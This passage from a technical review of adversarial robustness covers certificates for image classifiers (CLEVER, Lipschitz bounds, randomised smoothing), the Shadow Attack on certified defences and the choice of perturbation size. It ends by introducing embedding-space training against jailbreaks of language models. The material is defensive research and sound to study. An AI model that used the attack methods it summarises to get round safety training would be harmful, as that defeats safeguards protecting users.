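Goodfellow adds that computers round every number, so any function they evaluate is a staircase with very fine steps, and the theorem behind CLEVER never strictly applies. This usually does no harm, because backpropagation calculates slopes from formulas and not from differences between neighbouring values. It matters when a slope rounds to zero, as in the saturated networks of Nayebi and Ganguli. Goodfellow stresses that CLEVER estimates a bound and does not prove one. The score does not show when slopes have rounded to zero, so a high score may mean either that the model is robust or that the sampling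 found no usable gradients.

### The reply and what it repairs

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (*On Extensions of CLEVER*, 2018) answered that a designer who uses the score knows what the network does to its input, and so can run the staircase forwards but treat it as the identity function when computing gradients. The samples then measure the slope of the part of the network after the staircase, which is not zero. Athalye and colleagues had used the same kind of substitution to break thermometer encoding.

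Their test used a 121-layer network on ImageNet and two transformations that hide gradients, JPEG compression and a reduction from 8 to 3 bits per colour value. For random target classes, the average score was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.262 with fewer bits and 0.278 with JPEG compression. Neither transformation raised the score, which is correct because neither adds real robustness.

This fixes the problem when the user knows about the staircase function, but Goodfellow had already conceded that such a user could remove the function before computing the score. He was concerned about users who don't know about it, and the reply does little for them. Weng and colleagues note that CLEVER uses the network's scores before the softmax, so a saturated softmax does not affect it, and that sampling at many points helps to escape a distorted region close to the image. They also say that the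 CLEVER score is reasonable "unless backpropagation fails", but rounding inside the network can make it fail without anyone noticing.

The substitution also changes the quantity being tested. When an image is reduced to 3 bits, a colour value of 31 becomes 0, while a value of 32 stays at 32. An attacker who raises the value from 31 to 32, a change of 1/255, therefore moves the network's input by 32/255, but the substituted gradient is computed as if the input had moved by only 1/255. Even a perfect estimate of the substituted slope would not give a safe distance for the complete system.

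The same paper introduces a second-order score, computed by sampling the curvature in the ball and putting the largest value found into the formula for curvature-based certificates. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it averaged 0.036 for random targets, compared with 0.049 for the original score and 0.264 for the attack. Sampling can miss high curvature as easily as a steep slope, so Goodfellow's objection applies to this score too.

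### Lipschitz certificates

The theorem behind CLEVER goes back to Hein and Andriushchenko's *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017). Their proof adds up the slopes along the straight line from x to x + δ. Each slope is at most Lⱼ, so the lead over class j shrinks by at most Lⱼ‖δ‖. They choose the R that gives the largest safe distance.

The result is a certificate because it uses an upper limit on Lⱼ computed from the weights, without sampling. For a network with one hidden layer of smooth units, the input to a unit with weights u can change by at most R‖u‖₂ within an ℓ2 ball of radius R. This limits each unit's slope, and adding up the units' contributions limits the slope of the whole network. On the one-dimensional staircase, a true upper limit gives a safe distance of at most 1/255, because any larger ball contains a ramp. This is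 far below the true distance of 0.5, but the method never gives a distance above the true one.

Hein and Andriushchenko found that the computation needed for this calculation grows rapidly for deeper networks. Bounding the slope over the whole input space takes less computation. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a linear layer under the ℓ2 norm, the smallest such L is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. Multiplying the constants of all layers gives a valid constant for the network, but like the curvature bounds for deep networks, the product is usually much too large. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give 2²⁰, about a million, and a gap of 10 between the top two scores then certifies an ℓ2 distance of less than 0.00001.

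Lipschitz networks avoid the problem by design. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain, most of them use only layers with a constant of 1, so the whole network also has a constant of at most 1. The certified ℓ2 radius is then

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

where √2 enters because two scores can move towards each other at the same time. With L = 1 and a lead of 1, no change shorter than 0.71 alters the prediction. The calculation takes one run of the network.

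Training such a network means making the leads large while keeping the slope limited, which reverses the aim of a gradient penalty. In a two-class network with a constant of 1, the certified distance is the size of the score difference. It equals the true distance to the boundary only if the slope is exactly 1 all the way there. Otherwise it understates that distance.

A certifier based on a correct theorem can still give wrong results if its code has a bug. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that a published Lipschitz certifier certified any output in which all scores are equal, at every perturbation size. No score leads in such an output, so its radius should be zero. They used gradient descent to find inputs that triggered the error in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. They wrote their own certifier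 in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about a program.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's weights or slopes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a new one from it. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and returns the class that f is most likely to give for the noisy image. Suppose that f returns the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then the smoothed classifier's prediction is the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

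R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

The proof looks for the classifier that would lose most when an attacker moves the image. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy images by δ. Among all classifiers that return the top class with probability p_A on the original cloud, the one that suffers most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. With two classes, its probability for the top class falls to

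Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any other classifier does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula cannot be improved without knowing more about f than the two probabilities.

The argument holds for any f, even one with jumps, because averaging over noise smooths them out. Cohen and colleagues cite a result showing that Φ⁻¹ of each class's smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any f. Smoothing is thus another way to obtain a function as large as a network with a known maximum slope.

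#### Why these samples are enough

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so smoothing estimates it from random samples. CLEVER also uses random samples, but to estimate a maximum, the steepest slope, rather than an average. A region that covers a millionth of the noise can change p_A by at most a millionth, so missing it barely affects the estimate, but the same region may contain the steepest slope. Random samples can therefore give a confidence limit for p_A that is valid for every f, but no such limit for the steepest slope without further assumptions.

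Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for its probability, p_A. They set p_B to 1 − p_A. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. If all 100,000 copies give the same class, the lower limit for p_A is 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ, the largest that 100,000 copies can certify.

On their hardware this took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. The table gives their results for 500 test images, using the best of several noise levels for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images with a correct prediction and a certificate of at least the stated radius.

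| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Clean accuracy falls because of the noise, which is far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet input has a typical ℓ2 length of 194. The base classifier has to recognise images with that much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images.

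The certificate also doesn't stop an attacker from making the smoothed classifier decline to answer inside the radius. In practice, the classifier takes a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the image and gives no answer if the vote is close. If an attacker moves the image to where the top class has barely more than half the probability, the classifier will often decline. With 100 copies at σ = 0.25, it declined on 12% of images even without an attack.

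### A radius of 1.16 and an attack of 8/255

Suppose that σ = 0.5 and the classifier gives the top class with probability 0.99 and the next with 0.01. Then

R = 0.25 · (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

An ImageNet input with 224 by 224 pixels and three colours has 150,528 values. An attacker who changes every one of them by 8/255 moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of

(8/255) · √150,528 ≈ 12.2

which is about ten times as far as the certificate reaches. The largest ℓ∞ attack that always stays inside the certified ball is 1.16/√150,528 ≈ 0.0030, or 0.76/255, less than one level of an 8-bit image. For a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 values, the same radius covers 5.3/255.

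The two norms describe different attackers, so this does not make the certificate ten times too weak. Cohen and colleagues illustrate a radius of 1.0 as changing one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. The smoothing certificate covers all of these, including large local changes that an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 forbids, but not a faint change spread over the entire image. Which attacker matters depends on how the model is used.

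A conversion like the one above turns any ℓ2 certificate into an ℓ∞ certificate. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports in its literature review that earlier researchers reached state-of-the-art certified ℓ∞ robustness by converting Gaussian smoothing certificates this way, so the small ℓ∞ radii don't simply result from a poor choice of method.

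### The Shadow Attack

The attack in *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) ignores the certified radius and makes changes that are large in every norm but hard to notice. For each wrong class ȳ it searches for the δ that maximises

−L(x + δ, ȳ) − λ₁C(δ) − λ₂TV(δ) − λ₃D(δ)

The first term rewards confidence in the wrong class. C penalises the average change in each colour, TV penalises differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels, and D penalises changes that differ between red, green and blue. The resulting perturbation looks like soft light and shade over the picture. In one example, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labels a picture of a black swan, altered in this way, as a hook.

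In the attack on randomised smoothing, L is the average loss over 400 noisy copies of the altered image. Lowering this average makes f give the wrong class for nearly all the copies, which results in a large certified radius. The table gives the average radii for unaltered images and for attacked images with wrong labels.

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
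| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that attacked images get larger certificates on average. Their CIFAR-10 results support this. On ImageNet, the attacked images have a slightly larger average radius at the lowest noise level and a much smaller one at the other two. The ImageNet attack was weaker because the researchers tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes, as trying them all would have taken too long. Even a radius of 0.38, though, is a substantial certificate for a wrong answer.

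They also attacked a second kind of certificate. CROWN-IBP trains networks for interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values each pixel can take under an ℓ∞ limit and calculates the resulting range for every unit, layer by layer. An image gets a certificate if the predicted class has the highest score throughout the final ranges, whether or not the prediction is right. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, these networks gave certified correct labels to about 28% of unaltered images and certified wrong labels to about 33% of attacked ones. At 2/255, the paper's table implies that nearly half of the attacks obtained a certificate, but its text gives a figure of roughly 15%.

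The only evidence that the changes look natural is example pictures and the design of the penalties, with no test on human viewers. Some of the CIFAR-10 changes may be easier to notice than the usual faint noise, but a visible attack can still be useful if a person would give the image its original label.

#### Why the theorem survives

A smoothing certificate for an image x guarantees that every image in a ball around x gets the same label. The Shadow Attack produces an image x′ outside that ball, where the guarantee does not apply. The certificate for x′ guarantees that every image in a second ball, around x′, gets the same wrong label. Both certificates are valid, and balls with different labels cannot overlap, so the distance between x and x′ is at least the sum of the two radii. If the radii are 0.47 and 0.65, the CIFAR-10 averages at σ = 0.5, then x and x′ are at least 1.12 apart.

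It is a mistake to treat a large radius as a sign that the label is right. Whoever runs the classifier sees only x′ and does not know whether it is an original photograph. A radius of 0.65 proves that nobody made x′ by moving a differently labelled image by less than 0.65, but it does not rule out a longer move. *Position* (2025), a paper on what certificates contribute to security, notes that the certified radius at an adversarial example can be the distance back to the true class. Rotating an image can also take it far outside an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball while leaving its content the same.

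Brau and colleagues draw the same distinction between stable and correct predictions. A classifier that gives every image the same label would receive an unlimited radius for every image, including those it misclassifies. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which requires knowing the true label. The true label is known for test images but not for new ones, so certified accuracy describes how the model performs against attackers who stay within the radius and start from images like those in the test set.

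### Certified radii in 2025 and 2026

Smoothing and Lipschitz networks still give the best ℓ2 certificates, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. On ImageNet, researchers have improved smoothing by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying the image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) combines a denoiser with a vision transformer at noise level σ = 0.5. At one of the radii in its comparison, standard smoothing certified about 82% of the images. This figure includes images certified with the wrong label, so it is not comparable with the 37% certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues reached at radius 1.0. The noise level also limits the radius that such a system can certify. At σ = 0.5 with 100,000 samples, the radius cannot exceed 1.9, however good the network is.

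Much of the recent work tries to reduce the computation that certificates require. The main method in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces the many noisy copies with a quick proxy calibrated on 400 images. With an allowed false-certificate rate of 5%, the proxy certified 70.9% of the images, and at 10% it roughly matched standard smoothing. The guarantee holds on average over images, not for each one. An attacker can choose the images on which the proxy is wrong, so this is much weaker than a guarantee that has a 0.1% chance of failing because of unlucky sampling.

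*LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz certificates to networks with billions of parameters. It argues that smoothing is unsuitable where security is critical, partly because of its 0.1% failure rate and partly because each certificate takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs. The second reason is stronger, because the failure rate can be lowered with little loss of radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies agree, lowering the rate from 0.1% to 0.0001% shortens the radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and doubling the number of copies restores it.

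Other noise distributions give certificates in other norms. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods at ℓ1 radii, which limit the sum of all the changes. A method from 2020 has a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 69.8% at radius 0.5, 43.7% at 2.0 and 29.2% at 3.0. At radius 3.0, an attacker can change three colour values completely, or all 3,072 by about a quarter of one level each. The paper reports that its own method certifies more images than standard smoothing and is nearly ten times as fast.

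The speed comes from a linear approximation of the network around the image, which predicts the effect of the noise without running the network on thousands of noisy copies. The paper describes the resulting certificates as statistically sound, which requires the method to account for the linearization error over the whole range of the noise. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves an image by an ℓ2 distance of 14, eight times as far as changing every value by 8/255.

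## Models trained for one perturbation size and attacked at larger ones

A certificate guarantees nothing beyond its radius, and adversarial training prepares a network only for attacks up to a chosen size. A CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 classifies about half of the test images correctly under strong attacks of that size, but only about a sixth at 16/255. Training with larger perturbations can raise accuracy at 16/255, but it lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Robustness is also desirable only up to some perturbation size, because a large enough change alters what the image shows, and a network that keeps its original answer is then wrong.

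### Robustness curves and why they cross

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, define the robustness curve of a classifier as its error under attack at every size ε:

R(ε) = P( some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε gets a wrong label )

Robust accuracy is 1 − R(ε). If images that the model already gets wrong count as distance zero, R(ε) is the cumulative distribution of the adversarial distance, so it rises steeply at perturbation sizes where many images have their nearest error.

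Two such curves can cross. Suppose network A's nearest error is 2/255 away for half of the images and 20/255 away for the other half, while network B's is 6/255 away for every image. Under attacks of size 4/255, B classifies every image correctly and A classifies half of them correctly. At 8/255, A still classifies half correctly, but B classifies none correctly.

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove that the robustness ranking of two classifiers can change any number of times as the perturbation size grows. Given any two finite lists of sizes with no size in common, they construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every size in the first list, and the second at every size in the second list. The inputs are points on a line, with one class far to the left, the other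 far to the right and a wide gap between them. One classifier has its boundary near the left edge of the gap, so an attacker can push only points of the left class across it. The other has its boundary near the right edge, where the reverse holds. If the points of the two classes lie at alternating distances from these boundaries, the classifiers' robustness curves cross repeatedly.

The ranking of real networks also changes with perturbation size. The table gives accuracy under PGD for small CIFAR-10 networks that Risse and colleagues compared. Margin regularization pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

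| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularization plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularization for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training gives the best result at 1/255. At 8/255 it is the worst of the four defences, but only by one point. PGD may miss more errors on some of these networks than on others, so part of the differences could come from the attack. Still, a paper that tested only one of these sizes could have recommended either of two methods, depending on which size it tested. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported a single size.

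Göpfert and colleagues show that switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 only stretches a linear classifier's robustness curve by a constant factor. But the factor can differ between classifiers, so two curves may cross under one norm and not under the other. If the decision boundary is curved, the shape of the robustness curve can change as well. In one of their examples, every input lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a parabolic boundary, so the ℓ2 curve jumps from 0 to 1 at size 1, while the ℓ∞ curve climbs in steps.

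### A network trained at 8/255 and tested at 16/255

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at two perturbation sizes and attacked them at three. The attack in the table is GAMA-PGD, a strong 100-step variant of PGD. AWP combines TRADES with a step that perturbs the network's weights during training.

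| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD at 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 30.8% | 15.8% |
| PGD at 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 37.0% | 26.7% |
| TRADES at 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.6% | 33.3% | 19.3% |
| TRADES at 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.6% | 20.2% | 10.1% |
| AWP at 8/255 | 80.5% | 50.1% | 33.5% | 19.7% |
| AWP at 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.9% | 27.1% | 15.9% |

The network trained with PGD at 8/255 loses about four percentage points of accuracy for each additional 1/255, both below and above its training size. On MNIST, by contrast, robustness can drop abruptly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) reports 91% accuracy at ε = 0.3 for a network trained at that size, and 15% at 0.4. Risse and colleagues saw a milder change in networks trained at 0.1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.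 The slope of the curve changed at about 0.1, which may mean that training had moved the decision boundary just past the training size.

Of the two PGD networks in the table, the one trained at 16/255 does better only against attacks larger than about 9/255, a threshold estimated by interpolating between the measured sizes. For TRADES and AWP, training at 16/255 gives worse results at every attack size, including 16/255.

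### Curves that level off

According to Athalye and colleagues, one sign of a failing attack is that accuracy stays above zero however large the perturbation, so the curve of accuracy against perturbation size levels off above zero. The exception is a classifier that gives every image the same label, which keeps 10% accuracy at every perturbation size if the ten classes are equally common.

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, used this sign to correct an earlier claim that some settings of differentially private training make networks more robust. This training clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C and adds noise of strength σ, which limits what a network can reveal about any one training example. Earlier researchers had based the claim on seeing the success rate of PGD stop rising as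 ε grew. Boenisch and colleagues found the same plateau in one of two MNIST architectures, at C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3.

They then used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. With perturbations of ℓ2 size 1, it succeeded on 98.3% of images for σ = 2 and 93.6% for σ = 3, compared with 19.1% for a network trained without privacy. The networks with the plateau were therefore among the least robust. Private training had raised the share of gradients that were exactly zero and made many of the others much larger, so the gradients gave PGD little useful information.

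A curve that does reach zero is weaker evidence. Boenisch and colleagues also deliberately chose settings that masked gradients. The Carlini–Wagner attack, with no limit on perturbation size, succeeded on every image for all three resulting networks, although PGD's success rate levelled off. The check therefore has to use the same attack that produced the reported accuracy. Even then, an attack that succeeds at very large sizes may miss errors at 8/255.

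Shaeiri and colleagues trained an MNIST network at ε = 0.5, a size at which an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square. The network's accuracy was 80% against PGD with the settings used in training, but 30% against PGD with 1,000 smaller steps. Accuracy fell to between 14% and 20% when the attack took 2,000 steps along the gradient itself rather than its sign. The researchers concluded that the network had overfitted to a weak attack, much as networks trained on FGSM do.

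### Training for larger sizes

#### Starting from a robust network

Shaeiri and colleagues studied why adversarial training fails at large perturbation sizes. On MNIST, the loss on attacked training images hardly fell when ε was above about 0.35, so the network was failing to fit its training data rather than failing to generalize from it. Changing the architecture, optimizer or learning rate made little difference.

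They remedied this by starting from the weights of a network already adversarially trained at a smaller size, then continuing for five epochs at the larger one. Starting from the weights of an ordinarily trained network did not help. To see why the starting point mattered, they computed the loss along the straight line from the initial to the final weights. For a random start and a large ε, the loss along this line was not convex, which suggests that gradient descent may struggle to find weights with low loss. When training started from adversarially trained weights, the loss was close to convex. This fits their explanation, but a single line is limited evidence about a space with millions of dimensions.

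On MNIST, using extra epochs to move from a perturbation size of 0.3 to 0.4 raised accuracy at 0.4 from 15% to 90%. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 200 steps.

| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

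Increasing the training perturbation size to 16/255 is a gain, adding 14 percentage points of accuracy under attacks of that size while losing 12 on clean images. Increasing it to 32/255 produces a poor classifier that gets two thirds of clean images wrong. Its 16% accuracy under attack is not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

The two-stage method may not be necessary at 16/255. In tests by Addepalli and colleagues, PGD training at 16/255 did not fail, and its accuracy at that size was 26.7%, compared with 23.0% for the two-stage method. The two-stage network was more accurate on clean images, at 72.0% compared with 64.9%. These results suggest that, at 16/255, the starting point affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy more than whether training works.

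#### Allowing the label to change

Addepalli and colleagues blame the loss of clean accuracy on the training labels. At 16/255, an attack on a picture of a frog can make it look partly like a deer, but adversarial training still requires the model to answer "frog". Their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT), relaxes this requirement. The "oracle" is the label a person would give.

Training begins with small perturbations and increases their size gradually to 16/255. Up to 12/255, it is a form of AWP. Above that, it alternates between two kinds of attacked image:

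1. For images that may have changed their meaning, it runs PGD at a large size and moves the result back to the current size. The network does not have to reproduce its answer for the clean image. Its target is a weighted average of its predictions for the clean image and for the strongly perturbed one.
2. For images that should keep their meaning, the attack maximizes the loss minus a penalty on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look that other researchers had checked against human judgements. Here the target is the prediction for the clean image.

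The resulting ResNet-18 had 80.2% clean accuracy, 50.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 22.1% at 16/255. The corresponding figures for AWP trained at 8/255 were 80.5%, 49.9% and 19.2%. On a wide ResNet, the gain at 16/255 was 3.5 points, and clean accuracy was almost the same.

The relaxed labels explain less of this gain than the paper suggests. Removing both the averaged target and the LPIPS penalty raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under GAMA-PGD at 16/255 from 22.7% to 24.9% and lowered its clean accuracy from 80.2% to 77.2%. The improvement over AWP at 16/255 must therefore come from the rest of the training method, such as the gradual increase in perturbation size, while the relaxed labels recover clean accuracy. Giving up some robust accuracy for clean accuracy is sensible if the attack really changes the meaning of many images.

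Gradient attacks on a robust network tend to produce features of another class, so Addepalli and colleagues prefer to test at 16/255 with Square Attack and Ray-S, which use no gradients and mostly leave the content recognisable. Their ResNet-18 has 29.6% accuracy under these two attacks. The higher figure is appropriate only for an attacker who has to preserve the content and cannot find better perturbations that do so.

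Progress at perturbation size 16/255 has been slow. The penalty on outlying weights that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2026 gave lower accuracy under AutoAttack at this size than OA-AT did in 2022, though it used single-step training, which takes less computation.

### Attackers who do not need to hide

The size of attack a defence should withstand depends on what attackers can do, and few attackers have to stay within 8/255. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system in which an attacker would need changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to evade copyright detection, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a visible border. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Even where subtlety helps, attackers will often make a noticeable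 change if they can't avoid it.

Gilmer and colleagues' main physical example is a stop sign that a self-driving car has to recognise. Earlier researchers had visibly altered such signs. Suppose a white sticker covers 10 by 10 pixels of red paint in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and raises those pixels' green and blue values by 200. The ℓ∞ size of the change is 200/255, which is 25 times the usual limit of 8/255, so an ℓ∞ defence at 8/255 or 16/255 offers no guarantee against it. But because the sticker covers only 0.2% of the picture, its ℓ2 size is about 11.1, slightly smaller than the 12.2 of an attack that moves every value by 8/255. Gilmer and colleagues add that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which no image classifier can correct.

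Gilmer and colleagues tested how far robustness in a small ball carries over to visible changes. They attacked the best MNIST defence at the time, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which resists ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they changed only background pixels, with no limit on size, each digit stayed legible but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing random lines across the digits, which requires no knowledge of the network, also caused errors, with a median of six attempts per error.

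Raising ε does not solve this. A person hardly notices when a picture is shifted by one pixel, but for most images the shift is a large change in every ℓp norm. An ℓp ball large enough to contain the shifted picture also contains pictures of other things.

### When the true label changes

If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, the point halfway between them lies within D/2 of both. No classifier can give it both labels, so from ε = D/2 onwards, no classifier can be robust on both images. Shaeiri and colleagues derive the same limit for two equally common classes with normal distributions of standard deviation σ, whose centres are D apart. Under an ℓ2 attack of size ε, the lowest possible error is

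Φ( (2ε − D) / (2σ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At ε = D/2 the error is one half, so the best classifier does no better than a coin toss.

Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in several datasets. Half that distance is the smallest perturbation size at which two images of different classes can be turned into the same input.

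| Dataset | Smallest distance | Half of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | about 34/255 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | about 9/255 |

These limits concern only the closest pair in each sample, and most images are much further apart. But the limits are also optimistic, because an attacker can change what an image shows without turning it into another image from the dataset. In the examples that Addepalli and colleagues examined, low-contrast images changed their apparent class under smaller perturbations than high-contrast ones did. They place the first such changes on CIFAR-10 at around 16/255 and consider robustness at 32/255 practically irrelevant.

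#### Too much invariance

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a second type of adversarial example, called invariance-based, in which a change to the input changes the true label but not the network's answer. In the usual type, the network is too sensitive, and its answer changes although the true label does not.

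No choice of ε rules out both changing the prediction when the true label stays the same and keeping it when the true label changes. Suppose an image is at distance ε* from the nearest image with a different true label, and some images that share its label are further away. A network robust only up to ε* may still misclassify those more distant images, but a network robust beyond ε* must misclassify the image with the different label. A better distance measure would help, but a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

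They tested this on MNIST with 40 people as judges. An automatic method altered 100 digits to resemble another class within an ℓ∞ limit ε, and one of the researchers altered 50 by hand. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label. At ε = 0.3, 21% of the automatic alterations and 26% of those made by hand succeeded. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

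They then gave the 0.4 images to a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at that perturbation size. On the automatic examples, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the judges on only 63%. On the examples made by hand, it agreed with the judges on 12%, about as often as random guessing. The certificate is still valid, but standard robust accuracy counts these unchanged answers as successes, even where people see a different digit.

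Networks trained at larger perturbation sizes agreed with the judges less often. Even networks trained at sizes below 0.1 did worse on these images than an undefended network. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The experiments use MNIST because no method had achieved comparable robustness on natural photographs. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier findings. A change of 16/255 can make a photograph of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, while random noise of the same size has no recognisable meaning. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 have fooled human labellers, and changes of 32/255 can gradually turn one class into another. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that networks trained for 32/255, such as those of Shaeiri and colleagues, may already be too invariant.

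#### Human accuracy at 8/255

Some attacks seem to change an image's true label even at the standard size of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at this size, then had people label the attacked images that had fooled it. They estimate that human accuracy on attacked images levels off near 90%, because some of the images no longer match their original labels. The evaluation was small, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result conflicts with the common assumption, shared by Addepalli and colleagues, that attacks of 8/255 never change the true label. If the estimate is right, a network with 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 would be giving about a tenth of the attacked images labels that no longer fit them.

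### Small perturbations as a minimum test

Tests at small sizes are still useful. An error at 2/255 is still an error under any looser limit on perturbations. Göpfert and colleagues accept that ℓp norms match human perception poorly, but defend robustness within them as "a reasonable lower bound". Researchers can also assign the correct label to millions of new images in a small ball without human labelers. Gilmer and colleagues note that the norm ball began as a toy problem for this reason, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other attacks. They think this has not happened.

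A robustness measure can be a useful test but have drawbacks as a training target, because most defences lower clean accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by submitting unaltered images until the network gets one wrong. Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of this argument. He thinks the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that designers should weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy according to how often they expect attacks.

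If a defence lowers clean accuracy by *a* points and raises accuracy under attack by *b* points, it gives fewer errors overall when attacks make up more than *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the inputs. For one defence that Gilmer and colleagues discuss, this threshold was 7.1%. For the two PGD networks that Addepalli and colleagues trained, increasing the training perturbation size from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by 16.2 points and raises accuracy against attacks of 16/255 by 11.0 points. The larger training size therefore gives fewer errors overall only if more than about 60% of all inputs are attacks of that strength.

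## Language models: small changes to embeddings and changes of words

An attacker can change one colour value in an image by 1/255, but the smallest possible change to a text is to add, remove or replace a token. Inside a language model, each token becomes a vector, and a trainer can shift these vectors by any amount. Training against such shifts takes far less computation than training against attacks written as text. It protects models against some text attacks but often leaves them vulnerable to ones that rephrase a request. Evidence suggests that the direction of the shifts matters more here than their size, although no experiment has cleanly separated their effects.

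Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. The rest of the model is a differentiable function of these embeddings, so backpropagation gives a gradient for them just as it does for pixels. But someone typing a prompt can only choose embeddings that are in the table. If no other token's embedding lies within a given radius of any embedding in the prompt, the original is the only prompt of its length within that radius. A model that refuses the original prompt is then trivially robust to word replacements within that radius.

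Most of the attacks below are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer.

### Adversarial training on embeddings

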